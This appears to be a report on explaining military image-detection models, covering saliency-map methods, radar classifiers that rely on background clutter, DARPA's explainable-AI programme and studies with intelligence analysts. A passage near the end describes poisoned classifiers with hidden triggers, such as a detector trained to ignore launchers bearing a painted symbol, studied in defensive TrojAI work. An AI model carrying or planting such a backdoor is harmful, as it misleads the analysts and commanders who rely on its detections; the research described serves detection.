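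A model can also be right for a bad reason, as researchers have shown with real image classifiers. If every launcher in the training pictures stood in a cleared area, a model could learn to recognise clearings instead of launchers. It would pass its tests if the test pictures came from the same bases, but fail when a launcher moved onto a forest road. A reliabilist can rightly reply that this is another case of inadequate testing, but testers need some reason to suspect the clearings before they know to test for them, and an explanation can provide it.

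Machine errors also repeat. An analyst who mistakes one type of timber lorry for a launcher affects only the reports that analyst writes or influences. A model with the same weakness could spread the mistake to every tool it feeds, and Maven feeds more than 40. It might also flag the same lorry on ten successive satellite passes. A customer could then mistake the ten reports for independent confirmations, when all of them depended on one error. Analysts who trained together can share mistakes too, though probably on a smaller scale. But engineers may be able to correct a repeated machine error everywhere at once if someone notices it.

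The last difference is that an editor can question a person. An analyst who is asked why the vehicle isn't a lorry can point to its length, count its axles or admit to being unsure. However, people don't always describe their own reasons accurately. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

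An analyst's first impression of a launcher may be just as hard to explain as a machine's detection. Questioning the analyst is still useful, because it makes them return to the image and give reasons that the editor can check. If the vehicle in the image is 12 metres long and that type of launcher is 19, the editor has grounds to reject the identification, whatever prompted it.

Users of some newer software can ask a language model about detections that another AI system has made, as in a Palantir example that CSIS describes. The answer may be plausible without reflecting how the detector reached its result. For example, the language model might reply that a vehicle has the proportions of a launcher. This could help an analyst who then measures the vehicle, but it would not show that the detector had responded to those proportions.

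### Three uses of a detection

How much these objections matter depends on whether the analyst uses the detection as a cue to look further, as one item of evidence among others, or as the sole basis for a judgment.

A detection needs little explanation when it serves as a cue, or tip-off. If the analyst examines the image and reports only what that examination supports, it hardly matters why the model flagged it. Even a poor model can be useful in this role. According to Lawfare's review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, early detections were wrong more than half the time, yet during one raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

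Error rates and the argument for reliability therefore matter most here. The main danger is that the model misses launchers. Analysts who examine only flagged tiles will not see the ten missed in the example, or any that an opponent has learned to hide. Services can estimate how many the model misses by having people examine a random sample of unflagged tiles, but the sample must be large because launchers are so rare.

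When a detection is one item of evidence, the analyst needs to know how much weight to give it and whether it is independent of the rest. Error rates help only with the weight. Suppose an analyst reports that tracks lead from a garrison into the trees and that a model has detected a launcher there. If the model responded mainly to the tracks, the report counts the same fact twice. A faithful explanation could reveal this, so the argument about bad reasons matters here, as does the one about repeated errors when several reports rely on one model.

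A judgment that rests on the detection alone is open to all of these objections. If a flag has only a 15 per cent chance of being right, no one should report a launcher on the strength of it. At 64 per cent, the rules on analytic language would allow "likely", provided that the rate held in the conditions of that image and nothing else was known about the vehicle. More than a third of such reports would still be wrong. A much more reliable model could justify stronger language, but someone would have to keep testing it against current conditions and deception.

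Relying on detections alone is easier to defend for a count than for a claim about one vehicle. A service that knew the weaker model's false-alarm and miss rates could subtract the roughly 500 false flags it expected from the 590 it received, allow for the launchers it expected the model to miss, and correctly estimate that there were about 100. It would not need to know which flags were real. But if the false-alarm rate had risen unnoticed from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, the same calculation would give about 210.

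A commander deciding whether to strike one vehicle needs to know whether that particular detection is right, and an accurate total doesn't show this. A second source or a close look at the image will usually answer that question better than an explanation of the model. If there is no time for either, a faithful explanation might at least show that the score came from a stack of logs in the image.

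## Heat maps on satellite and radar images

An explanation can show that a score came from a stack of logs only if the explanation is faithful to the model that produced the score. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, or heat map. Developers can compute one in many ways, and two methods often give quite different maps for the same detection.

### How the methods work

Let *F*(*x*) be the score that a model gives to an image *x*. The simplest method measures how fast the score changes when one pixel, *xᵢ*, gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. This rate is the gradient:

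∂*F*(*x*) / ∂*xᵢ*

Software can compute the slope of the score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. The weakness of this method is saturation. Many classifiers produce their score with an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1. At a score of 0.99, the slope is about a twenty-fifth of what it is at 0.5. A launch tube might account for most of the rise in the score to 0.99 and still show up only faintly on the heat map, because making it a little brighter barely changes the score.

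Integrated gradients avoid this problem. The software starts from a baseline image *b*, often plain black, turns it into the real image in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*t*

The attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*), the whole rise in the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, illustrates how the sum recovers a contribution that the plain gradient misses. But the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, because *xᵢ* − *bᵢ* is zero. This matters for radar images, where a vehicle casts a nearly black shadow whose outline can help identify it.

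Grad-CAM works on a network's internal feature maps instead of on pixels. Each feature map is a coarse grid recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient over all *Z* cells of feature map *Aᵖ* to obtain a weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive totals:

*wₚ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*F* / ∂*Aᵖ*, summed over the cells

map = max(0, Σ *wₚAᵖ*), summed over the feature maps

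Grad-CAM's averaging can blur several objects into one. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one.

Occlusion requires no access to the inside of the network. A tester slides a plain patch across the image, runs the model at each position and records how far the score drops, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* with the patch). Each pixel's attribution is the average of these drops over all the patch positions that covered it.

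Random masking, or RISE, hides many scattered areas at once. The tester generates *N* random masks *Mᵢ*, in which 1 means visible and 0 hidden, multiplies each mask by the image (written ⊙) and averages the masks, weighted by the scores:

(1/*N*) Σ *F*(*x* ⊙ *Mᵢ*) *Mᵢ*

RISE gives high values to pixels that tend to be visible when the model's score is high. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a neutral comparison because the method relies only on a model's outputs. An intelligence service could therefore apply it to a sealed model bought from a supplier.

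An object detector such as the launcher model returns boxes as well as scores, so it needs a modified version, D-RISE. For each masked image, D-RISE multiplies each new box's score by its overlap with the original box and keeps the highest result. A box that scores 0.8 and overlaps by half counts as 0.4. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) used 2,000 masks per detection. At that rate, a million detections would take two billion runs of the model, so an agency that receives millions of detections a day could use D-RISE on only a selection of them.

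LIME divides the image into *M* segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores:

*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w_Mz_M*

Here *zₘ* is 1 if segment *m* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight *wₘ* is the segment's attribution. The fit gives more importance to versions that resemble the original image. LIME replaces the network with a readable model that should behave similarly on images close to this one.

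### Sharing out a score between launcher and ground

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here they divide the model's score among the image's cues or regions.

Suppose the launcher detector scores 0.10 when a tester hides both the launcher and the scorched ground around it. It scores 0.40 with only the launcher's shape visible, 0.60 with only the scorched ground visible and 0.90 with both. Revealing the shape raises the score by 0.30 whether the tester does it first (from 0.10 to 0.40) or second (from 0.60 to 0.90). The shape's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.30. Revealing the ground adds 0.50 in either order, so its Shapley value is 0.50. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.80, and the background contributes more to the score than the launcher does.

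For *n* cues, the Shapley value of cue *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other cues, |*S*| is the number of cues in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those cues are visible. The factorials average over all the orders in which a tester could reveal the cues. Two cues require four scores, but 15 image segments would require 32,768, so practical software estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

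The tester also has to decide what to put in place of the hidden part of the image. Suppose the score of 0.40 came from painting the ground black, and the model gives the same vehicle 0.70 when the tester replaces the scorched earth with grass. If the other scores stay the same, the shape now adds 0.60 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, an average of 0.45. The ground's average falls to 0.35. The shape has become the more important cue, although neither the model nor the original image has changed. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, used tables of financial and medical data to compare eight versions of Shapley values that differ in this choice. Attributions computed against a baseline of zeros did not agree with those computed by filling the gaps with values from real records.

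### Why two maps of one detection differ

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 per cent ran into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

The methods often disagree because they measure different things. Suppose that the launch tube and the cab are each enough to produce a score of 0.90, and that the score without either is 0.10. Occlusion gives each part zero because covering one leaves the other visible, so the score doesn't change. Shapley values give each part 0.40 because they divide the 0.80 difference equally between the two. Both results are correct, but an analyst who receives a heat map without the name of the method and the baseline cannot know which effect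 it shows.

### Testing a map against its model

Researchers test heat maps against the model, because disagreement between maps does not prove that any particular one is wrong. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two simple tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A map that reflects what the model has learned should change greatly in both cases.

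Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. On a satellite image, such a map would outline the launcher neatly whatever the model had used to detect it. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the attributions soon changed, but a person could still make out the original object in the map.

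*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed a modified test on pictures that contained several objects. The type of model matters too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three detectors and rated how much the maps changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD, but the two guided-backpropagation methods scored only 1 on Faster R-CNN. A service therefore can't approve a method once and use it with every detector, although the randomisation test used only 15 images.

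These checks can expose a useless map but cannot show that a map is accurate. Researchers mostly assess accuracy with deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked pixels and measure how quickly the score falls. A faster fall suggests a more faithful map. Insertion tests reverse this by starting from a blank image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first.

Both tests, like Shapley values, require choosing what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on this choice. It also proved that this happens even with a model that only multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a model, setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its brightness, which favours methods that combine the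 two, such as integrated gradients. Adding random noise instead changes the score by an amount that depends only on the weight, which favours plain gradients. Insertion rankings depended less on the replacement, but 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images so altered that they no longer resembled the training data.

A poor choice of filling for the removed regions can also hide differences between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heat maps for a model that classifies breast scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. When they blacked out regions, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 on deletion, where lower is better, and a random map scored 0.355. When they instead blocked the regions inside the network, the random map scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336. A reader who saw only the first test could have concluded that the maps were worthless,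 although the second suggests that some were informative.

Heat maps are also hard to test on satellite images. Klotz and colleagues applied five heat-map methods to three collections of land-cover images. They used a score that compares the attributions with the drop in the model's confidence when parts of the image are deleted. Occlusion averaged 0.73 and Grad-CAM 0.71, against 0.40 for random maps, so the maps contained some information about the models. But when the researchers checked their two faithfulness measures for reliability, the measures scored only 0.56 and 0.60 out of 1. In one image, covering part of a field with a black patch raised the model's score for farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. Farmland and forest also fill large areas, so a model still has plenty of evidence after a tester deletes part of them. Deletion tests may work better on a small, compact object such as a launcher.

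Florez-Zela ran such a test on an object detector, using pedestrians in two collections of street video. D-RISE maps were clearly more faithful than those from EigenCAM, a method that needs less computation. They scored 0.112 on deletion, where lower scores are better, and EigenCAM's scored 0.350. But weak detections appeared to have more faithful maps than strong ones, mainly because their scores had less room to fall. Even among detections of similar strength, D-RISE did somewhat worse on one collection than on the other. An agency that had checked its maps on desert images would have to check them again on forest images, just as it would have to recheck the detector's accuracy.

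In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for heat maps, using a detector of AI-made or AI-edited photographs. Deleting the highlighted area had to lower the detector's score more than deleting an area chosen without using the model. Of 17 maps, 12 beat a random map on edited photographs and eight did so on fully generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM did better than random, although Grad-CAM had passed the sanity checks of 2018 and was among the best methods for the breast scans. Its coarse maps may be poorly suited to traces of AI generation, which are spread across the whole picture. No method has proved faithful across all these models and images, so users need test results for their own detector.

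Test results can mislead. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing faithfulness measures. Picard and colleagues warn that testers could pick a filling that favours a particular method, and a supplier would have a commercial reason to do so. Someone can also tamper with the map. Poolpol and colleagues cite experiments in which invisibly small changes to an image altered its saliency map. A missile crew could hardly make such changes from the ground, but an intruder with access to the digital image might be able to.

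### Radar models that recognise the ground

The best-documented military example of a model that gives correct answers for a bad reason comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by reflections from the ground, called clutter. For more than 25 years, researchers have measured progress using MSTAR, a US military collection of radar images of ten vehicle types, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. Modern networks identify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly.

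In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time. Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset covering 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of terrain.

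| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Training on the background reduced accuracy in new scenes, where a network trained only on vehicles scored eight percentage points higher than one trained on whole images. Pretraining a model on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. With the vehicle removed from the image, the pretrained model scored four to six points higher than the ordinary network, which suggests that it relied more on the background. The two did about equally well on whole images from familiar scenes, so a buyer who compared only the usual accuracy figures would have missed this difference.

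Shaya trained separate networks for each kind of image, so the results show that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not how much a network trained on whole images relies on it. Belloni and colleagues had tested this directly in an earlier experiment, which Shaya summarises. When they removed the clutter from the images given to an already trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle. The altered images looked unnatural, which may explain part of the fall.

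Tests of recognition accuracy exposed the problem before attribution did. Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005, based on such tests, that several methods were exploiting the clutter. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues then measured the reliance with Shapley values. They calculated how much the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter each contributed to the decisions of eight networks. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. In the network where it reached 50 per cent, the vehicle's share was only 27, yet that network identified 98 per cent of the test images correctly. Dividing each image into three meaningful regions gave a figure that an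 overseer could understand, which a heat map of individual pixels would not have provided.

Heat outside the vehicle can be legitimate. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) also reports that shadows matter to radar networks, and a shadow reflects the vehicle's shape. An analyst used to photographs could see heat on the shadow and wrongly conclude that the network was relying on irrelevant background.

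### Where the model looked and what it used

A heat map shows where in the image the model found something it used, but not which property it used there. If the map highlights a launch tube, the model may have responded to the tube's length, its brightness or its round end. Testers need to know which of these it was to judge whether a drainpipe on a lorry would fool the detector.

Li and colleagues had to change the images to find out what information their networks were using from the clutter. They suspected it was the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground, which differed between vehicle types but was similar in the training and test images. When they randomised this contrast, the clutter's contribution fell, so contrast was one of the cues. Networks with many parameters still relied on the clutter, and Li and colleagues concluded that these had memorised its texture. A heat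 map could have highlighted the same patch of ground whether a network was using contrast or texture.

Some cues, such as the radar's viewing angle, have no location in the image for a heat map to mark. Shaya trained a network on images in which one group of vehicle types was missing at a particular radar angle, while the other types were present. When the missing types then appeared at that angle, 45 degrees from the nearest angle in their own training images, the network labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as a type it had seen there. It had apparently learned to associate the look of that angle with the types it had seen there. A heat map might highlight the vehicle even when the model misidentified it. Shaya proposes a remedy that doesn't require explaining the model. Because the angle is always known, the system can pass an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training example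 is too far away in angle.

### Whether maps help developers find faults

Many defenders of heat maps accept that analysts should not treat them as proof, but argue that developers can use them to find faults. The radar research supports this, since Grad-CAM revealed the reliance on clutter. But the researchers already had reason to suspect the clutter.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attribution maps can reveal a false cue that nobody knows to look for. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in X-rays and dog photographs and trained models on them. When the researchers knew the cue and tested images that contained it, the maps revealed the tag and the stripes but did much less well with the blur. When the tested images did not contain the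 cue, as might happen if a developer did not know about it, none of the methods reliably distinguished the faulty models from the sound ones. Some maps also highlighted a planted cue that the model did not use, which could lead a developer to look for a fault that did not exist.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about false cues. Among those who had been warned, only a method based on named concepts helped, and only when the cues were visible. Most participants were probably less expert than a team that builds military detectors, and such a team would have more time. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.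 However, a developer looking at heat maps may not notice a difference between explanations that software can measure.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) finds that a heat map's scores on faithfulness tests poorly predict how useful the map is in practice.

Masking experiments like Shaya's give firmer evidence and need only about two extra training runs for each setting. Someone must decide in advance which region to hide, but a heat map can help with that choice. A developer who saw heat on stacked logs could paste the same logs into images of empty clearings and count how often the detector reports a launcher.

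## DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

Tests of heat maps check an explanation against the model but do not show whether it helps the person reading it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, spent four years on that question. Its explainable AI programme began in May 2017 and was aimed more at people who depend on a system's output than at the engineers who build it. David Gunning, who launched the programme, listed the questions these users ask in a 2016 briefing, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it.

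### Aims and organisation

DARPA gave its researchers problems in two areas, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Each combined a military need with an important kind of machine learning, according to the agency's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Analysts need models that classify what is in the data. Autonomous systems often use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions to take. In the briefing's example of analysis, a model picks out two trucks being loaded in a video and explains its choice, and an analyst decides whether to report the finding.

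Eleven teams from universities and companies developed the systems. Five worked only on analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, was independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon. David Aha of the laboratory co-wrote the article that describes the programme.

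DARPA seems to have scaled back some of its original plans. The 2016 plan was to compare all the teams on common problems set by the evaluator, but in 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers would help to choose the problems. The studies described below used different tasks, so they can't show which team's method was best. DARPA had also asked the psychologists for a computational model that would predict how well an explanation would work, but the 2019 schedule lists only a theoretical model. A computational model might have let developers discard poor explanations before testing them on people.

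### The assumed trade-off with accuracy

The programme started from the assumption that more accurate models are harder to explain. Gunning's briefing illustrated this with a chart that put deep learning at one end and decision trees, which work through a series of simple questions, at the other. The chart was "notional", showing an expected pattern rather than measurements. DARPA wanted methods that made models easier to explain while keeping their performance high. Some teams changed deep networks to learn features people could name, some built readable models, and others fitted a readable approximation to a black box, as LIME does.

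By July 2021 the programme's manager, Matt Turek, could cite an explanation method that had improved accuracy. His slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a new classification with the evidence the model used in training and corrects the answer if they don't match. It raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on types of aircraft and from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds. Explanation methods therefore need not reduce accuracy, but Guided Zoom improves an opaque network without making it readable, so the figures don't show whether a readable model could do as well. The slides still included the trade-off chart, which was still labelled notional.

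### From explanation to appropriate trust

In IHMC's evaluation model, an explanation should improve the user's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system works and where it fails. That should help the user and the system perform better together. The user's initial trust or mistrust should then become appropriate trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Gunning and Aha list five things to measure, shown here with examples from the launcher detector.

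| Measure | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Check the explanation against set criteria | A specialist checks whether a heat map is clear and complete |
| Satisfaction | Ask users to rate the explanation | Analysts rate how useful the heat map was |
| Mental model | Ask users to predict what the system will do | Analysts predict whether the detector will flag a timber lorry |
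| Task performance | Measure how well users do the job | Testers count how many launchers analysts correctly report |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Test whether users know when to trust the output | Testers count how many true and false alarms analysts accept |

The teams were to test people on the same system with full, partial and no explanations, and also on a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. Comparing it with the standard system shows whether making a model explainable has reduced its performance. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the psychology team's review of earlier research, notes that performance can have several dimensions. An explainable drone might be slower because it has to interact with its user, yet succeed more often.

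A better mental model does not guarantee better judgments. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare gave radiologists examples chosen to explain how a model diagnosed collapsed lungs. According to Turek, the radiologists were better at predicting the model's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Similarly, an analyst might be able to predict when the detector will report a launcher without knowing whether one is there.

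### Predicting when an image model will be wrong

One of the programme's image studies tested whether explanations help people anticipate a model's mistakes. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) used a model that answers questions about photographs. Its 90 participants, in six equal groups, completed 10,513 trials. In each trial, they saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. In some trials, five of the groups also saw explanations, such as heat maps, labelled objects or a sentence about the relevant part of the picture.

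People who saw explanations made better predictions overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. This is encouraging because it could reduce overreliance. However, participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the system was right but with worse predictions when it was wrong, so in those cases the explanations people found most helpful also misled them most.

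The group that saw every type of explanation did no better than the others, and some of its members said in interviews that there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted. Another group, which could redraw the system's heat map and see how the answer changed, was more confident than the other explanation groups but less accurate.

Some of these explanations would be hard to reproduce in intelligence work. The system used its heat map to select from object labels and descriptions that people had written beforehand, and a service would have no such notes on a new satellite image. A person's fluent description of a launch tube could also make the model seem to understand more than it does.

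In a similar experiment, partly funded by DARPA, explanations made no significant difference to how well people predicted a model's successes and failures. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested 280 online workers with two kinds of heat map, one of them Grad-CAM, and with charts of the model's confidence. Practice helped much more than explanations did. Workers without practice predicted correctly about 63 per cent of the time, while those who had first made 50 predictions and learned after each one whether the model was right reached about 76 per cent. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

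An imagery unit could copy this with little effort by showing new analysts 50 of the detector's past hits and errors. The benefit might be smaller, though, because each worker saw only one question, repeated with different pictures, while a detector is used on many kinds of terrain.

Explanations may help more when the task can't be done well without them. In *Can You Explain That?* (2019), players questioned an AI system to identify a secret image among several. In a version that forced them to rely on the explanations, they won more often and needed fewer questions than without explanations.

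### Mistaken beliefs about the machine

People also have their own theories about how a machine works. For *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues recruited experienced players of the strategy video game StarCraft II, who could hand half of their troops to an AI helper. The researchers used hidden rules to make the helper fail in about a third of the rounds. One rule made it stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

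Players did not improve significantly until they received explanations of the helper's actions. They then made better decisions about when to use it, and some moved their own troops to draw enemies out of the area where the helper failed. But many had been hard to convince. Some wanted to abandon the helper after a few failures, and others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. The researchers had participants read the explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play.

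An imagery analyst who is told that a radar model recognised a tank from the ground around it could make the same mistake, because no trained analyst would identify a tank that way.

The experiment was a favourable test, because the researchers had planted failures that a short explanation could describe. In their earlier work on the arcade game Amidar, no short explanation of this kind was available. The agent played well, but its score collapsed after small changes to the game, and the team concluded that it had memorised its moves and so had no further reason for any of them. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more predictable system may sometimes make a better partner than a more capable one. If so, the trade-off DARPA assumed may matter less than it seems, because people do not always make the best use of the most accurate model.

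### After-action review for AI

In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how their team at Oregon State University came to believe that users needed a method for working through explanations. In their first study, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each saw heat maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. No group became reliably better at predicting its moves.

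The team then adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised in the 1970s. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator and the person assessing the agent consider what should happen. The assessor then describes what did happen, explains why and records a lesson. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from the whole set.

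Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the method on 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations of an agent that was losing a game and looked for faults in its reasoning. There were ten faults, including one in which the agent expected a building to produce two soldiers in a round when the rules allowed only one. The 33 people who used the method reported 13.2 problems each on average, against 6.3 for the other 32. They found 23 per cent of the faults, compared with 8 per cent for the other group, and 18 per cent of their reports were correct, compared with 12 per cent.

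Reviewers therefore found almost three times as many faults, but they still missed most of them, and the great majority of their reports were wrong. Both groups saw explanations, so the result shows the value of the review, not of the explanations. The review combined several changes, including extra questions and a rule that participants finish one part of the explanation before starting another, so it is unclear which helped.

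Participants had up to 40 minutes for each of two decisions, which is far too long for fast targeting. The method would suit testers deciding whether to accredit a detector, or analysts reviewing last month's false alarms. They could predict which sawmills the model would flag, compare their predictions with the results and then use heat maps to look for the cause.

### What users preferred and what helped them

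The programme's studies had about 12,700 participants, according to Turek. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Such large numbers make small effects easier to detect, but online workers don't have an analyst's training or responsibility for the result.

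Turek reported without qualification that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but the lessons about performance were more conditional. Explanations help only when the task is hard enough. They are more useful when the AI is wrong, and especially in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse. Measurements can also change over time.

A service should therefore not choose an explanation tool by asking analysts which one they like. In the experiment by Alipour and colleagues, asking users could have favoured the explanations that misled people most when the system was wrong. Turek reported that people trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. But greater trust is not always an improvement, because an analyst who came to trust a launcher detector whose flags are right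 only 15 per cent of the time would make more mistakes.

### Tools, measures and later work

DARPA planned to leave behind a library of software that defence and commercial developers could adapt. A year after the programme was due to end, the Pentagon's operational testing office profiled it in *XAI* (2022). Neither the plan nor the profile shows that analysts use the tools.

The programme did work directly with the intelligence agencies' own research body, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Their joint work, part of IARPA's TrojAI project, dealt with poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has altered to make mistakes when a hidden trigger appears. An attacker might, for example, train a detector to ignore any launcher with a certain symbol painted on its roof. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the programme's explanation tool identified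 poisoned classifiers better than automated systems did. This use is promising, but it helps the people who test a model before release more than the analyst who receives a detection.

The programme's evaluation model may prove more useful than its software, because it assesses separately whether users like an explanation, understand the system and do their job well. Research has been slow to build on the psychologists' work. Rong, Leemann and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) and found that such studies were still sparse and drew on hardly any cognitive or social science. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) still describes results on trust, understanding and performance as often inconsistent.

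The standard test of a mental model, which asks people to predict what an AI system will do, is also in doubt. In a later study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the usual ways of scoring these predictions can mislead, and they try a different measure. Right-or-wrong scoring, for example, gives a near miss the same score as a wild guess.

In the second half of the 2021 slides, Turek turned to the problem of evaluating decisions that have no right answer. The proposal was to give a system difficult scenarios and measure how closely its choices matched those of selected human decision-makers.

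## Experiments with imagery analysts and other professionals

Most of the people in DARPA's studies were online workers, so the results may not hold for trained analysts. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports two experiments with staff from the American intelligence agencies, one on satellite images. Hood came from NGA and did the research as a fellow of the National Intelligence University.

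### Counting cars with random advice

In the first experiment, Hood asked 75 analysts with a background in geospatial intelligence to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. Hood told them that an AI system had counted the cars too, and that they could use its answer or ignore it. A randomly chosen half saw only the system's count, which Hood called the "low explainability" format.

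The other half saw the "high explainability" format, a table of statistics for six models, each with its own count. For the sample image, the counts were 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24. The analysts learned to find the model with the lowest values on two standard measures of statistical fit and to treat its count, in this case 4, as the system's best estimate.

In fact, no AI system had looked at the images. A program drew each recommended count at random from a range centred on the true number, and Hood made up the statistics in the table. Two imagery analysts had established the true numbers beforehand.

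Only 47 people finished, 25 with the simple format and 22 with the table. They had about eight years' experience on average. The average error was 35 per cent lower with the table (3.94) than with the simple format (6.06, p = 0.03).

The effect size printed in the monograph is far too large. Hood gives Cohen's *d* of 3.35. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores, and a value above 3 would mean that almost everyone with the table beat almost everyone without it. Hood appears to have divided by the standard errors, which show how uncertain the averages are and are much smaller than the spread. The test statistic, *F*(1, 45) = 5.37, implies a more ordinary figure:

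*d* ≈ √5.37 × √(1/25 + 1/22) ≈ 0.7

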